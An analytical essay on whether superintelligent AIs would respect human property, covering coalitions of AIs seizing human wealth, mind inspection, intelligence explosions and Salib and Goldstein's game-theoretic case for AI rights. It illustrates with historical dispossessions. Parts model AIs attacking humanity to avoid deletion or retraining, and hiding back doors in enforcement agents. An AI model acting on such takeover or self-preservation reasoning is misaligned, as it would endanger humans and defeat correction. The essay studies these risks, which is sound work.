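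Being poor would not necessarily make humans safe either. As their share of wealth shrank, the added risk of robbing them might shrink too, because robbing a few poor people might alarm nobody.

### The farmer and the hen

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that robbing humans would alarm other AIs. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn does not conclude that the farmer is a thief. AIs could likewise take everything humans own while respecting each other's property. If other AIs saw it that way, the added risk *q* would be zero, and even a tiny gain would make the robbery worthwhile.

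Grace had the same worry. A sharp line between humans and AIs would make joining an attack on humans less risky, since each AI would expect the others to take the AIs' side. It would also make the attack look like a special case, so fewer AIs would fear being next. She suggested that humans would be safer among a wide variety of robots and mixtures of human and machine, because the line would be harder to draw. Hanson similarly recommends that people and robots live among each other and use the same institutions, so that many natural alliances include both.

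Assadi adds that most ways of dividing the world into two sides do not lead to war, even when the division is natural. He asks why AIs would unite against humans when they could form coalitions of AIs and humans, or fight among themselves.

A superintelligence could presumably work out who was human, even if the line was blurred, and seize only their accounts. But if humans' property were mixed with AIs', more AIs would lose something in the seizure. An AI that had lent money against a woman's land, or owned half of her company, could lose its claim if the thieves didn't honour it. Such ties would probably matter less as human wealth shrank relative to the rest of the economy.

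Even a small chance of setting a precedent could deter AIs from robbing humans. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that later AIs will treat the robbery as a precedent for robbing any weak owner, and that this would raise its own risk of losing everything by 10 percentage points. The robbery then raises its overall risk by one percentage point, which is enough to cancel the gain from robbing humans who own 1% of all wealth. Yudkowsky and Soares show that AIs could respect each other's property but not humans' without contradicting themselves. For the robbery to be attractive, the AIs would also need to be confident that later AIs would keep making that distinction.

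People's treatment of animals is some evidence that fear of setting a precedent would not stop AIs from taking human property. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the host Daniel Filan pointed out that people don't spare pigs for fear that AIs will one day follow their example. Assadi replied that pigs take no part in any agreement not to kill, and that most people have never considered that more powerful minds might come after them. AIs would know from the beginning that better AIs were coming. Filan noted that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk, who are the most likely to have thought of the precedent, though many of them may doubt that AIs would take any notice of it.

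Assadi also thinks the main reason people don't trade with animals is that animals cannot understand an offer. He borrows Grace's example of ants, which could clean the insides of pipes if anyone could explain the job and the pay to them. Humans can already talk to AIs and make contracts. A shared language could allow trade to begin, but it would not make AIs want anything from people whose work was worthless.

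### Owners who do no work

Filan also objected that an AI could support property rights for everyone who did useful work and take the property of everyone who didn't, without drawing a line between humans and machines. The usual reasons for protecting property are that owners need to know who may use what, and that people work and invest more if they can keep the proceeds. Neither gives AIs much reason to protect owners who produce nothing. Alaskans differ from such owners because they work, could put up some resistance, and are in much the same position as other Americans.

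Assadi answered by imagining successive types of AI, A, B and C, each better than the last. All of them do useful work when humans no longer can, but better AIs will eventually make type A useless too. It will then be an idle owner living on its savings, just as humans are. If the AIs have already established that anyone may rob idle owners, type A will have helped create the rule that ruins it. An AI that expects to become obsolete therefore has a reason to protect the property of owners who are already obsolete.

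This is a good answer as long as AI keeps progressing and old AIs cannot keep up. Filan suggested that AIs might be upgraded repeatedly, since their makers could design them for it from the start. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too. Filan thought this would be harder, because nobody designed the human brain to be easy to modify, and even an uploaded brain would have the same structure. Upgrading humans need not be as cheap as upgrading AIs, only cheap enough for humans to do useful work again.

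Progress might also reach its limits, leaving AIs that nothing could replace. Assadi replied that the economy might keep changing even then. The AIs that were best at making one fashionable product might not be best at making the next, so a change in tastes could make an AI obsolete. This seems a less reliable protection for humans, because an AI that could design any product well would face little risk from such a change.

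Some AIs might never expect to become useless, and they could be strong enough to rob humans by themselves. Filan imagined such AIs doing 60% of the world's work, weaker AIs doing 40% and humans doing none. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might respond to a robbery by striking or demanding higher pay. If the strongest AIs owned 60% of all wealth and seized the humans' 1%, they would become about 1.7% richer, so they would end up worse off if a strike lost them more than that.

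But the strongest AIs might rob the weaker ones as well. Filan pointed out that the strongest could then run copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers, which would be worth more to them than anything they could take from humans. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy the computers first, since a data centre is easier to ruin than a field. He also expected small, simple AIs to remain the cheapest way to do repetitive work, in which case the strongest AIs would have to replace any they destroyed. If Assadi is right, weaker AIs would have some bargaining power, but humans would benefit only if the weaker AIs used it on humans' behalf.

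The AIs could also draw the line between earned and inherited property. An obsolete AI might have earned its property through its own work, whereas a person born after machines took over would have inherited hers. A rule that protected earned savings but abolished inheritance would reassure AIs, which might never die and so never leave anything to heirs. People who had worked before automation could keep their homes, but their children would not inherit them. Humans would be safe in the long run only if AIs expected any such exception to spread eventually to AI property.

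### If AIs could inspect each other's minds

AIs would fear the precedent set by robbing humans because they cannot be certain what other AIs will do. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs might remove much of this uncertainty by inspecting each other's minds. An AI could then check that another AI willing to rob humans would never rob AIs. If inspection proved too difficult, the AIs might redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. They might also merge, or jointly build an AI that they all trusted to represent their interests. Humans could not safely take part in such arrangements, because they could not tell an honest design from one meant to cheat them.

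Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans, but not perfectly. They would still face the commitment problem, and each would have private information that could prevent a deal. Sharing a neural network's internal numbers might not solve either problem, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it, and weaker parties might not be able to inspect it properly.

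AIs could endanger humans without coordinating perfectly. If humans own 1% of all wealth, the AIs need only trust each other enough that robbing humans adds less than one percentage point to each AI's risk. If humans own 0.01%, the added risk must be below 0.01 percentage points. Assadi is probably right that AIs will keep some doubts about each other, but it is much harder to say whether those doubts would be large enough to protect humans.

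Better coordination would also make it easier to replace one focal point with another. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right overnight in 1967, after years of planning. Any driver who had switched alone would have risked a crash, but the change was safe because everyone made it together. AIs could similarly agree on a date after which human deeds would be void but AI deeds would remain valid, with guarantees for any AI concerned about the change.

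Assadi argued that being worse at coordination is not enough to make someone lose his property. Amazon uses contracts and software that a beach ice cream vendor could never understand, but it does not rob him. Assadi thought the vendor is safe because he and Amazon share a system of property rights. Filan thought AIs might develop something as far beyond human cooperation as language is beyond anything ants have. Assadi replied that some AIs would probably lack it too, and that these AIs would not want it to become a condition for owning property.

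The ice-cream seller is protected by police and courts that Amazon does not control, and humans in this scenario would not have that protection. The governments that control the police and courts have millions of voters who are no better at running a corporation than he is. The example shows that very unequal owners can live under one law, but not that the law would survive if Amazon enforced it.

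Assadi's argument is helped by the fact that even an AI that could read every existing mind would not know what later AIs would want. If AIs could reliably build successors that respected their predecessors' property, they would not need to protect humans to set an example. Otherwise, they would be in much the same position towards their successors as humans are towards AIs now, so they would have a reason to support a rule that protected everyone whom newer AIs had surpassed. The argument is therefore strongest if making AIs with the right values remains difficult even for superintelligences.

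### When one AI is enough

None of this applies to a single dominant AI. It would have no partners to frighten and no stronger AI to punish it, and it would not depend on anyone else's work or investment. Assadi agrees, and thinks property rights would do little to help if one AI could do everything it needed by itself, or if a well-coordinated society of AIs quickly outgrew the rest of the world economy.

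He considers both unlikely because he expects AIs to gain power gradually. They could gain it rapidly through a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software and the improved AIs then make further improvements faster. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, this happens if *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles, is above 1. If *r* is below 1, progress fizzles out. Assadi thinks there is about a 50% chance that *r* has recently been above 1. But recent progress relied on growing supplies of chips and data. During an explosion, there would be no time to make many more chips, and AIs would have to produce all new data themselves. He therefore puts the chance of an explosion at 5–10%. This figure is largely a personal judgement, because he describes the estimates of *r* as extremely noisy.

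Assadi also expects AIs to work alongside humans for a significant period because their skills are uneven. The models he had in mind could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. These examples will soon be out of date, but his argument requires only that AIs surpass humans at different jobs at different times. During that period AIs would use human contracts, banks and land registers, and he thinks they would still be stuck with that system after human labour became obsolete.

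Power could become concentrated even after a slow start. Grace observed that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could organise a takeover more easily than millions could. A society of ten billion AIs might consist of copies of only four or five models. If the copies of each model trusted one another completely, whether humans kept their property could depend on an agreement between four or five parties.

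Having many independent AIs also carries a risk. Filan worried that each might have a small chance of robbing humans, perhaps 0.5%, and that one robbery could set off others because there would be less left to preserve. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one attempt would be 39% with 100 AIs and over 99% with 1,000. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning, but suggested that the other AIs might step in to protect the system. They would be the standing majority that Grace describes, which would easily deal with one reckless thief as long as its members still expected each other to punish theft from humans.

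### A law written for machines

AIs could respect every human property title and still make human life impossible. If AIs wrote laws for their own benefit, they would prohibit the kinds of harm that AIs suffer, presumably including damaging a neighbour's data centre or shading its solar panels. But they could tolerate air that people cannot breathe and industrial waste heat that ruins farms people still own.

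A broad rule against making another owner's property worthless would cover a farm ruined by heat, and AIs might prefer a broad rule because nobody could foresee every way one AI might harm another. A narrow rule that listed particular kinds of damage would probably leave out those that matter only to living things. Even AIs that feared setting a precedent that could be used against them would have little reason to add those kinds, since no AI would expect to need breathable air.

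## What does history show about the property of the weak?

No AI has ever seized people's land, but writers on both sides of the argument about AI cite the many cases in which other people did. If robbing a weak group usually endangers the robbers' own property, AIs would have a reason to leave humans alone; otherwise, a shared law may protect humans less than Assadi hopes. It also matters whether the victims already lived under the same law as the robbers, and whether they survived. The table gives short answers for five cases.

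| Case | Were the victims inside the takers' legal system? | Did the takers' own property become less secure? | Did the victims die? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet War Communism, 1918–21 | Yes | Yes, for almost everyone | Many did, above all from hunger |
| Native American land in the United States | Partly, through treaties | Hardly at all | Very many did, largely from disease |
| Cherokee removal, 1838 | Partly, and the Supreme Court had ruled in their favour | Hardly at all | Perhaps a quarter did |
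| Tasmania, from 1803 | On paper | No | Nearly all did |
| Expulsion of Asians from Uganda, 1972 | Yes, though many were not citizens | Yes | Few did |

### When the state takes almost everything

War Communism, the Bolshevik government's economic policy during the Russian Civil War, is Assadi's main example of what happens when property becomes insecure. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned grain from peasants and suppressed private trade. Scholarly figures broadly support Assadi. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) estimate that national income within the later Soviet borders was 82% of its 1913 level in 1917, 50% in 1918 and 38% in 1921. Between 1917 and 1921, large-scale industry shrank by 78% and agriculture by 44%.

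The civil war must have caused some of this, but Markevich and Harrison think confiscation did more damage than the fighting. Output fell fastest before the fighting reached its worst, and it fell most steeply in the industries that the state had nationalised. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, though they also say that year is the worst documented. About a fifth of the fall in national income that year came from the old army going home, because they count soldiers' services as output, but that doesn't explain the fall in factory output. The reason is clearer in farming, where peasants had no reason to grow a surplus because they had to hand it over.

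Moscow lost half of its two million people between 1917 and 1920, and Petrograd shrank from 2.5 million to 700,000, according to Koenker's *Urbanization and Deurbanization in the Russian Revolution and Civil War* (1985). Many of these people had gone to villages, where a large number of workers still had parents, or wives and children. *Depopulation of the Cities*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes how typhus and cholera threatened those who had nowhere to go. Markevich and Harrison put excess deaths at 13 million, but that figure covers 1914 to 1923 and includes the First World War and the famine of 1921, so we can't tell from it how many people died because of confiscation.

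War Communism is good evidence that an economy collapses when a government robs the people who do its work. Humans in this scenario would do no useful work, so Russia's landlords and shareholders are a closer match. Peasants seized the landlords' estates in 1917 and 1918 with the new government's approval. When the government allowed markets again in 1921, it let peasants sell their grain but did not give the estates back. The economy still recovered, because farms and factories needed producers who were safe from confiscation more than they needed their old owners. By 1927–28 national income was about 10% above its 1913 level. Income per head was still 3% below its 1913 level and roughly a quarter below the prewar trend, but after a world war and a civil war it is hard to blame much of that on the absence of landlords.

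But the peasants who took the estates did not keep them for long. From 1929 Stalin's government forced the peasants into collective farms, and the famine of the early 1930s killed between 5.5 and 6.5 million people. This looks like the chain of robberies that Assadi thinks AIs would fear, although Stalin might have collectivised the farms no matter who owned them.

The 1930s are a warning in a way that War Communism is not, because a strong, well-organised Soviet state starved people it considered less important without total production collapsing. Markevich and Harrison point out that the state was intact by then and could take food from peasants and forced labourers, who died, to feed soldiers and industrial workers.

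### Native American land

When takers rob only one easily identified group, the takers' own property often stays safe. Farrell, Burow and colleagues measured the largest US case in *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (2021). They used treaties, court cases, government records and tribes' own publications to find where each tribe had lived, and compared this with the land it holds today. Tribes once had a documented presence on about 7 million square kilometres of what is now the contiguous United States. Today their recognised land covers 427,000 square kilometres, a fall of 93.9%. If an area is counted once for every tribe that used it, the fall is 98.9%.

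About 42% of the tribes have no recognised land. The rest hold an average of 2.6% of their former area, with a median of 0.4%. Farrell and colleagues counted a whole county as tribal land if a tribe had lived in any part of it, so they may have overestimated the former areas. But even if the true total were half their estimate of 7 million square kilometres, the loss would still be about 88%.

The land that tribes kept was often land that settlers did not want. It has nearly two more days a year above 100°F than their former lands, gets 23% less rain, and is 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas. It is also lower and less rugged, which may make it easier to farm. If AIs left humans some land, they might likewise choose the land least useful to AIs.

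Even property the AIs had no use for might not be safe if they later found one. The Osage bought their own reservation in Oklahoma and kept the mineral rights. When oil made them rich, courts appointed white guardians to manage many people's money, and some of the guardians stole it. In the 1920s at least two dozen Osage were murdered, several of them for their shares of the oil income. This happened even though the Osage held valid titles under American law, in a country where other people's titles were very secure.

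Settlers who received tribal land could sell it, mortgage it and leave it to their children. The American economy grew enormously over the same period, and there is little sign that landowners in Ohio invested less because the government had broken its treaties with the Shawnee. This seriously challenges the view that robbing one group makes everyone else afraid of being next. Assadi could answer that tribes were mostly outside the settlers' legal system, so nobody inside it had reason to worry.

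Most estimates of the Native population before Europeans arrived are in the millions, and the 1900 census counted about 237,000 people. Diseases such as smallpox caused a large share of the decline, often before settlers had reached Native land. Farrell and colleagues measured land, not deaths, so their figures don't show how many people died because they lost it. The epidemics show that newcomers can destroy most of a population without intending to, and a superintelligence's industrial expansion might do the same to humans.

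### The Cherokees and their court case

Assadi accepts that Native Americans lost more than most conquered peoples, but argues that the worst of it was a mistake even from the takers' point of view. Thomas Jefferson's policy was to persuade tribes to farm as the settlers did instead of hunting. On AXRP, Assadi said that tribes would then have needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and that the United States could have acquired the rest through "a kind of carrot and stick" sale. He thinks the policy was working with the Cherokees until settlers invaded their land and President Andrew Jackson abandoned it. In Assadi's view, Jackson's decision made other tribes distrust American promises and led to more wars.

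By the 1830s the Cherokees had done much of what a weaker group should do if Assadi's argument is right. They had adopted settled farming, written a constitution modelled on the American one, and taken their complaints to court. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority on Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to its white citizens by lottery. In 1838 the army began forcing some 16,000 Cherokees to move to what is now Oklahoma. By the usual estimate, about 4,000 of them died.

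The Cherokee case is the closest to the point in the scenario where human claims can no longer be enforced. The Cherokees had a treaty and a Supreme Court judgment, but nobody with an army would enforce either. The Court regarded them as a separate, dependent nation, so they were only partly integrated into the American legal system, and that degree of integration did not protect their property.

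Assadi is probably right that removal caused large losses for the United States. The Seminoles of Florida also refused to go, and more than 1,400 American soldiers died in the war that followed. But soldiers and taxpayers bore those losses, while the winners of Georgia's lottery got farms. Removal could leave the country worse off overall and still appeal to the people who pressed for it. Assadi attributes Jackson's policy partly to racism and concludes that it is weak evidence about what a rational AI would do. An AI might well have no such prejudice, but a group of AIs could still rob humans if other AIs bore most of the losses.

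Jefferson's policy isn't very comforting either. Filan pointed out that it also involved taking land, and Assadi agreed that it was economically rational but did not claim it was just. It would have left the Cherokees alive on about a tenth of their territory. An AI that followed the same reasoning might show humans how to live in less space, perhaps in sealed buildings with lamps for their crops, and take everything else.

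### Tasmania

Assadi regards Tasmania as the most plausible case in which colonizers clearly gained by taking everything. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many technologies, though anthropologists dispute how many. The British arrived in 1803 and wanted the grasslands for sheep. Aboriginal Tasmanians lived in small groups with no central government that could sign a treaty. Assadi concludes that the gap in technology was enormous and that the two peoples did not share a system of property.

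British officials said that Aboriginal Tasmanians were subjects of the Crown and protected by its law. Around 1830 the governor's staff had boards painted to explain this, with one picture of an Aboriginal man being hanged for killing a colonist and another of a colonist being hanged for killing an Aboriginal man. In practice, the colony hanged four Aboriginal men in the 1820s but never hanged a colonist for killing an Aboriginal person. The law also did not recognise Aboriginal Tasmanians' land as property, so the colonists broke no property law by fencing it.

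Fighting, disease and the loss of their hunting grounds killed most of the Aboriginal Tasmanians, who had probably numbered several thousand. The government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most died, and by 1847 only 47 were left. An Aboriginal community exists in Tasmania today, and many of its members descend from women who lived with seal hunters on the nearby islands. The colonists' land titles, which came from the Crown, were never in danger.

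Filan suggested that the gap in power between AIs and humans would eventually be as wide as the one in Tasmania. Assadi agreed, but he hopes that by then a long history of sharing one property system would outweigh that gap. None of these cases tests this directly, because even the Cherokees' ties to American law were only a few decades old.

### Uganda

The expulsion of Uganda's Asians is better evidence for Assadi. Families from the Indian subcontinent had settled there under British rule, and by 1972 they ran much of the country's trade and industry. That August, the dictator Idi Amin gave them 90 days to leave. Some were Ugandan citizens, but officials rejected many of their papers. At least 50,000 people left with little more than they could carry. Amin's government gave their shops, factories and farms to soldiers and allies, many of whom soon ruined the businesses.

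Nobody's property was safe afterwards. In September 1972 soldiers took the chief justice, Benedicto Kiwanuka, from the High Court and killed him. Amin's regime may have killed as many as 300,000 Ugandans before Tanzanian troops overthrew it in 1979. The new owners did not do well in the long run, because a later law let the expelled families reclaim their property, and they got back thousands of buildings and businesses.

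The expulsion alone did not cause all this. Amin had seized power in a coup the year before and was already killing opponents, so the robbery of the Asians may have been one result of lawlessness rather than its source. Much of the economic damage came from losing people who knew how to run factories and import spare parts, and AIs that expelled humans from an automated economy would have no comparable loss.

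Most of the expelled Asians survived because Britain, Canada, India and other countries took them in. The Russian workers had villages to return to, and even the Cherokees had somewhere to go, though the journey was terrible. People who lost their homes to a superintelligence would need a refuge that it had left alone or that somebody else controlled.

### Secure for some

Haber, Razo and Maurer (2003) argue in *The Politics of Property Rights* that a government can protect property as a private good, guaranteeing the rights of chosen owners while leaving everyone else's weak. Economists often assume instead that it must protect everyone's property or nobody's. A government strong enough to protect the chosen owners is also strong enough to rob them, so they need a reason to trust it. According to the book, they get one by sharing their profits with a powerful group, such as generals or party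 bosses, that would punish the government for cutting off this income.

They tested the theory on Mexico. Porfirio Díaz, who dominated the country from 1876 to 1911, built a system of this kind with manufacturers and bankers. Revolutions, assassinations and coups followed until 1929, but except between 1914 and 1917 they had little effect on the size, ownership and productivity growth of Mexican manufacturing. When governments fell, the manufacturers rebuilt the same arrangement with new enforcers. As Ponce Ugolini (2006) says in a review, the book challenges the traditional view that property is secure only where politics is stable.

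Outsiders in the same country fared very differently. *What/Whose Property Rights?* (2020) examines the selective enforcement of land rights in liberal Mexico. Laws of the period required villages to break up the land they held in common, and estates and land companies acquired much of it. So the government strengthened some property rights while it destroyed others, and this did not scare investors.

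In 1911, Emiliano Zapata led an uprising in the Mexican state of Morelos to demand the return of village land that sugar estates had taken. Later governments broke up most of the great estates. The estate owners' property had become less secure, but only because the villagers they had robbed could fight and the country's new rulers needed the villagers' support.

American slavery lasted longer than Díaz's system. For about two centuries the law reliably protected white people's property, which included other people. Free whites did not conclude that they would be enslaved next, because everyone could tell from skin colour who was at risk. Slavery ended when a stronger power, the Union army, defeated the slaveholders. Humans dispossessed by AIs would have no stronger power to defend them unless some other AIs took their side.

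Under this theory, weak owners might become insiders by sharing their income with the powerful. A manufacturer under Díaz was safe because powerful people drew an income from his factory. Humans might similarly give some AIs a permanent share of the income from human-owned land, on condition that humans keep owning it. This would work only while the AIs could not collect more by taking the land.

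### Weak owners who kept something

Conquerors have usually left most people alive and let many of them keep their property. Assadi mentions that Aztec royalty became Spanish nobles after the conquest of Mexico, because this made the country easier to govern. He also repeats a story about the Mongols, who supposedly planned to kill the farmers of northern China and turn their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that they would gain more by taxing the farmers.

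Assadi's best example is India, where royal houses such as Hyderabad's kept their lands throughout British rule. More than 500 princely states still covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent in 1947. The British annexed several states in the 1840s and 1850s, but resentment of this helped cause the rebellion of 1857. The following year Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and annexation largely stopped. By then the British had learned that princes were cheap administrators and that seizing their states was dangerous.

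In each of these cases the conquerors gained something from the people they spared, such as taxes, obedience or help in governing. Humans in this scenario would pay nothing that AIs could not take and would have no followers for AIs to manage. The Mongol case is a particular problem for Assadi's argument, because the farmers survived by being worth more alive than the grass that would have replaced them. An indifferent superintelligence making the same comparison would choose solar panels over humans.

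The treatment of India's princes after 1947 may be a better guide, because by then nobody needed them. The Indian army took Hyderabad in 1948. Its ruler kept his life and much of his fortune, but violence during and after the invasion killed tens of thousands of ordinary people. India's constitution guaranteed the former princes a tax-free income in return for giving up their states. In 1971, a little over twenty years into this bargain, Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the payments. The princes survived as private citizens, and some still own palaces.

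Retired people are the most reassuring comparison, since millions of them live on property and pensions without working, and hardly anyone tries to rob them. Assadi said on AXRP that he didn't want to rely too much on this comparison, because humans have particular norms about the old. Retired people are also less safe when institutions fail. In 1992 Russian prices rose about 26-fold, which wiped out most of what pensioners had saved, even though nobody had set out to rob them and the law still recognised every account.

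Nazi Germany shows what can happen to people who cannot work when their government stops valuing them. In 1940 and 1941 it secretly killed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people, although they were Germans living under German law. Its propaganda had long complained about the cost of keeping such people. Protests by relatives and clergy who cared about the victims led Hitler to halt the programme officially, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients less visibly.

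### What the takers had in common with their victims

Humans who seize property need the same things as the people they rob. A settler who seized a cornfield wanted to grow corn, so the land stayed fit for humans, and the former owners could still live nearby or somewhere similar. No conqueror has had a reason to boil the sea or remove the oxygen from the air. History therefore probably understates how deadly expropriation by machines would be.

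Some people on the side taking the land also sympathized with those losing it. The missionary in *Worcester v. Georgia* went to prison for defying Georgia's laws on Cherokee land. Clergymen and politicians in Britain campaigned against the treatment of Aboriginal Australians, though too late to save most Aboriginal Tasmanians. An AI trained on human writing might have something like this sympathy, but there is no historical evidence about that.

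Hatred can also lead to extermination. Assadi observes that wars of extermination typically grow out of irrational ideologies, as the Holocaust did, or out of threats meant to deter an enemy. An indifferent AI would not hate anyone, so the historical record may overstate the danger in that respect. People have rarely killed a whole population merely to use its land more efficiently, but few of those who seized land could have replaced everything its people did and had no use for any survivors.

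### Horses

Humans and horses lack the needs and most of the feelings that groups of humans share. Horses never owned anything, so Americans broke no law and set no precedent for taking property when they let the number of horses fall by more than 90% between 1915 and the early 1950s. Around 1915, roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and tractors later freed that land for other uses.

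The horse population fell gradually, by an average of about 7% a year. A horse can live for 25 years, so if owners had stopped breeding horses in 1915, almost none would have been left by 1940. A population can therefore collapse without a massacre if its keepers stop replacing those that die. AIs that controlled food and housing could cause human extinction in the same way over about a century, by making it too expensive to raise children.

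Horses could not stop this. Humans might see it coming, but once they could no longer enforce their claims, they would be like a racehorse in its stable, able to use what they had only as long as someone more powerful allowed it.

The later recovery to almost 10 million horses gives some reason for hope. Americans kept horses despite the tens of millions of acres of possible cropland at stake, because some people liked riding and could afford it. A minority was enough to sustain about one horse for every 30 Americans, and most Americans have never owned one. Because there were many potential keepers with different tastes, the species' survival did not depend on any one person's opinion. Humans might likewise find a few keepers in a society of AIs with varied aims, if the other AIs allowed it, but a single dominant AI would be the only potential keeper.

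Americans also kept the horses that suited them. Riding breeds flourished, while some heavy working breeds, such as the Suffolk Punch in England, nearly died out. Owners decide which horses breed, where they live and when to put them down. Many horses are healthy and well fed, and some get better medical care than poor people do. Humans who survived because AIs were fond of them might live comfortably too, but the AIs would choose how many humans there were and what they were like.

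## Would trade with humans, or legal rights for AIs, make peace pay?

An AI might also leave humans in peace because it gains more by trading with them than by robbing them. A baker wants his customers alive, even if he neither loves nor fears them, because he earns his living by selling them bread. If AIs wanted something that only living, willing people could supply, they would have a similar reason to want humans alive.

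The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make a detailed case for giving AIs legal rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026). They propose letting capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Their aim is to protect humans, so the proposal does not depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve rights.

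### Why both sides attack

Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it at will. If the AI resisted, the government would side with the company. An AI whose goals differ somewhat from the company's can therefore expect to be replaced sooner or later, and it could be sure of preventing this only by disabling humanity as a whole. Humans who understood this would have a reason to strike first.

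Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down or changing their goals. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening the AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect to lose everything.

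The numbers are illustrative. Only their order matters, and that order is also an assumption. If war destroyed so much that attacking a peaceful opponent brought in only 2,500, each side would do best to stay peaceful if the other did, and peace would be possible without any rights for AIs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

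### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

Suppose the law forbade companies to delete an AI or change its goals, but let them keep it working for them all day. Humans would then choose between exploiting the AIs and ignoring them, and the AIs would choose between attacking and obeying. In Salib and Goldstein's version, exploited AIs get a payoff of 1,500 if they obey and 1,000 if they attack, so they now do better by obeying. Humans get 3,500 by exploiting obedient AIs and 3,000 by ignoring them, so they do better by exploiting them, and the result is a kind of peace.

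This peace depends on humans continuing to exploit the AIs. If humans left the AIs alone instead, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by obeying.

It also disappears if the numbers change slightly. The right must transfer more than 1,000 to the AIs, or they will fight, and it must leave humans with more than 3,000, or humans will stop exploiting the AIs. Both are possible only if an unopposed attack is worth more than 4,000. If it is worth 3,999, no transfer works, although the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

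The AIs would also have little reason to believe the right would last, because humans would lose whatever it gives the AIs and so would be tempted to withdraw it. The commitment problem makes this worse, since humans who expect the AIs to grow stronger have a reason to attack while they can still win.

### From one encounter to thousands of trades

A contract can leave both parties better off. Suppose a buyer agrees to pay 3 for goods they value at 6. The buyer and the seller each gain 3, compared with 1 each if they keep what they have. Without a court, either could cheat and get 5, leaving the other with nothing, so neither would risk going first. If the victim can sue, a cheat gets only 2, so both do better by keeping their word.

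Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because the loser of a war would have no court left to sue in, but they could use contracts for ordinary business. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computer time to spend on its own goals. The AI would need property rights to keep its earnings, and a right to sue for injury so that nobody could bully it into a bad deal.

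Salib and Goldstein then combine the two games. In each round, a side can trade or attack. Trading brings each side 3 and lets the game continue. Attacking a side that is trading brings the attacker 5,000 and ends the game. Since 1,667 trades bring a side 5,001, it gains more from peace than from conquest if trade lasts at least that many rounds.

Trading still isn't safe unless the other side trades too. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains stable. Let *V* be each side's total from lasting trade, and *p* the probability that the other side will trade. Trading is the better bet if

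*pV* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

| Rounds of trade | Total for each side | Trade only if the chance that the other side will trade is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

If the two sides expected 1,667 rounds, each would need to trust the other almost completely. If they expected a much longer relationship, they would need far less trust. Salib and Goldstein think the law could also increase trust. Giving AIs rights while humans could still make them work without pay would be more convincing than a promise, because humans would be giving up something valuable.

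If both sides are impatient enough, trade never overtakes conquest, however many rounds they play. Salib and Goldstein ignore impatience, and say that including it would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. That holds if each side values every round 0.05% less than the one before, since trade then overtakes conquest after 3,583 rounds, but at 0.06% it never does. With one trade a day, this limit corresponds to discounting the future by about 20% a year, so all but very impatient AIs could still gain more from trade. With one trade a year, only an extremely patient AI would keep the peace.

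The game also fixes an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it lost everything it had gained from earlier trades. An AI that kept those gains could trade 1,667 times, then attack, and finish with 10,001. To stay at peace, such an AI would always have to expect at least 1,667 more rounds, however long it had been trading. If both sides knew when trade would end, the AI would plan to attack shortly before then, humans would plan to attack before that, and so on back to the first round. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a game with no known end.

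They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence between humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A survey of research on relations between states found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But in all these cases both sides could work and both could fight. Even then, trade does not always prevent war. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 although each was among the other's best customers.

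### What humans could sell

Humans can keep trading only while they have something to sell. AIs might buy land or minerals from them, but once the AIs had bought what they wanted, humans would have only their work left to sell.

Salib and Goldstein think human work might stay valuable even if AIs became better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by doing it. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice would lose $500 in legal fees by doing the work herself, so she hires Betty, although Betty is slower.

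An AI can copy itself, so unlike Alice it would not run short of time, but it might run short of chips. Suppose the AI can use one chip for an hour either to do research worth $100 to it or to direct robots that service ten server racks. A person can service one rack an hour. Servicing a rack itself costs the AI $10 of research, so it gains by hiring a person at any wage below $10 an hour, even though the AI services racks ten times as fast.

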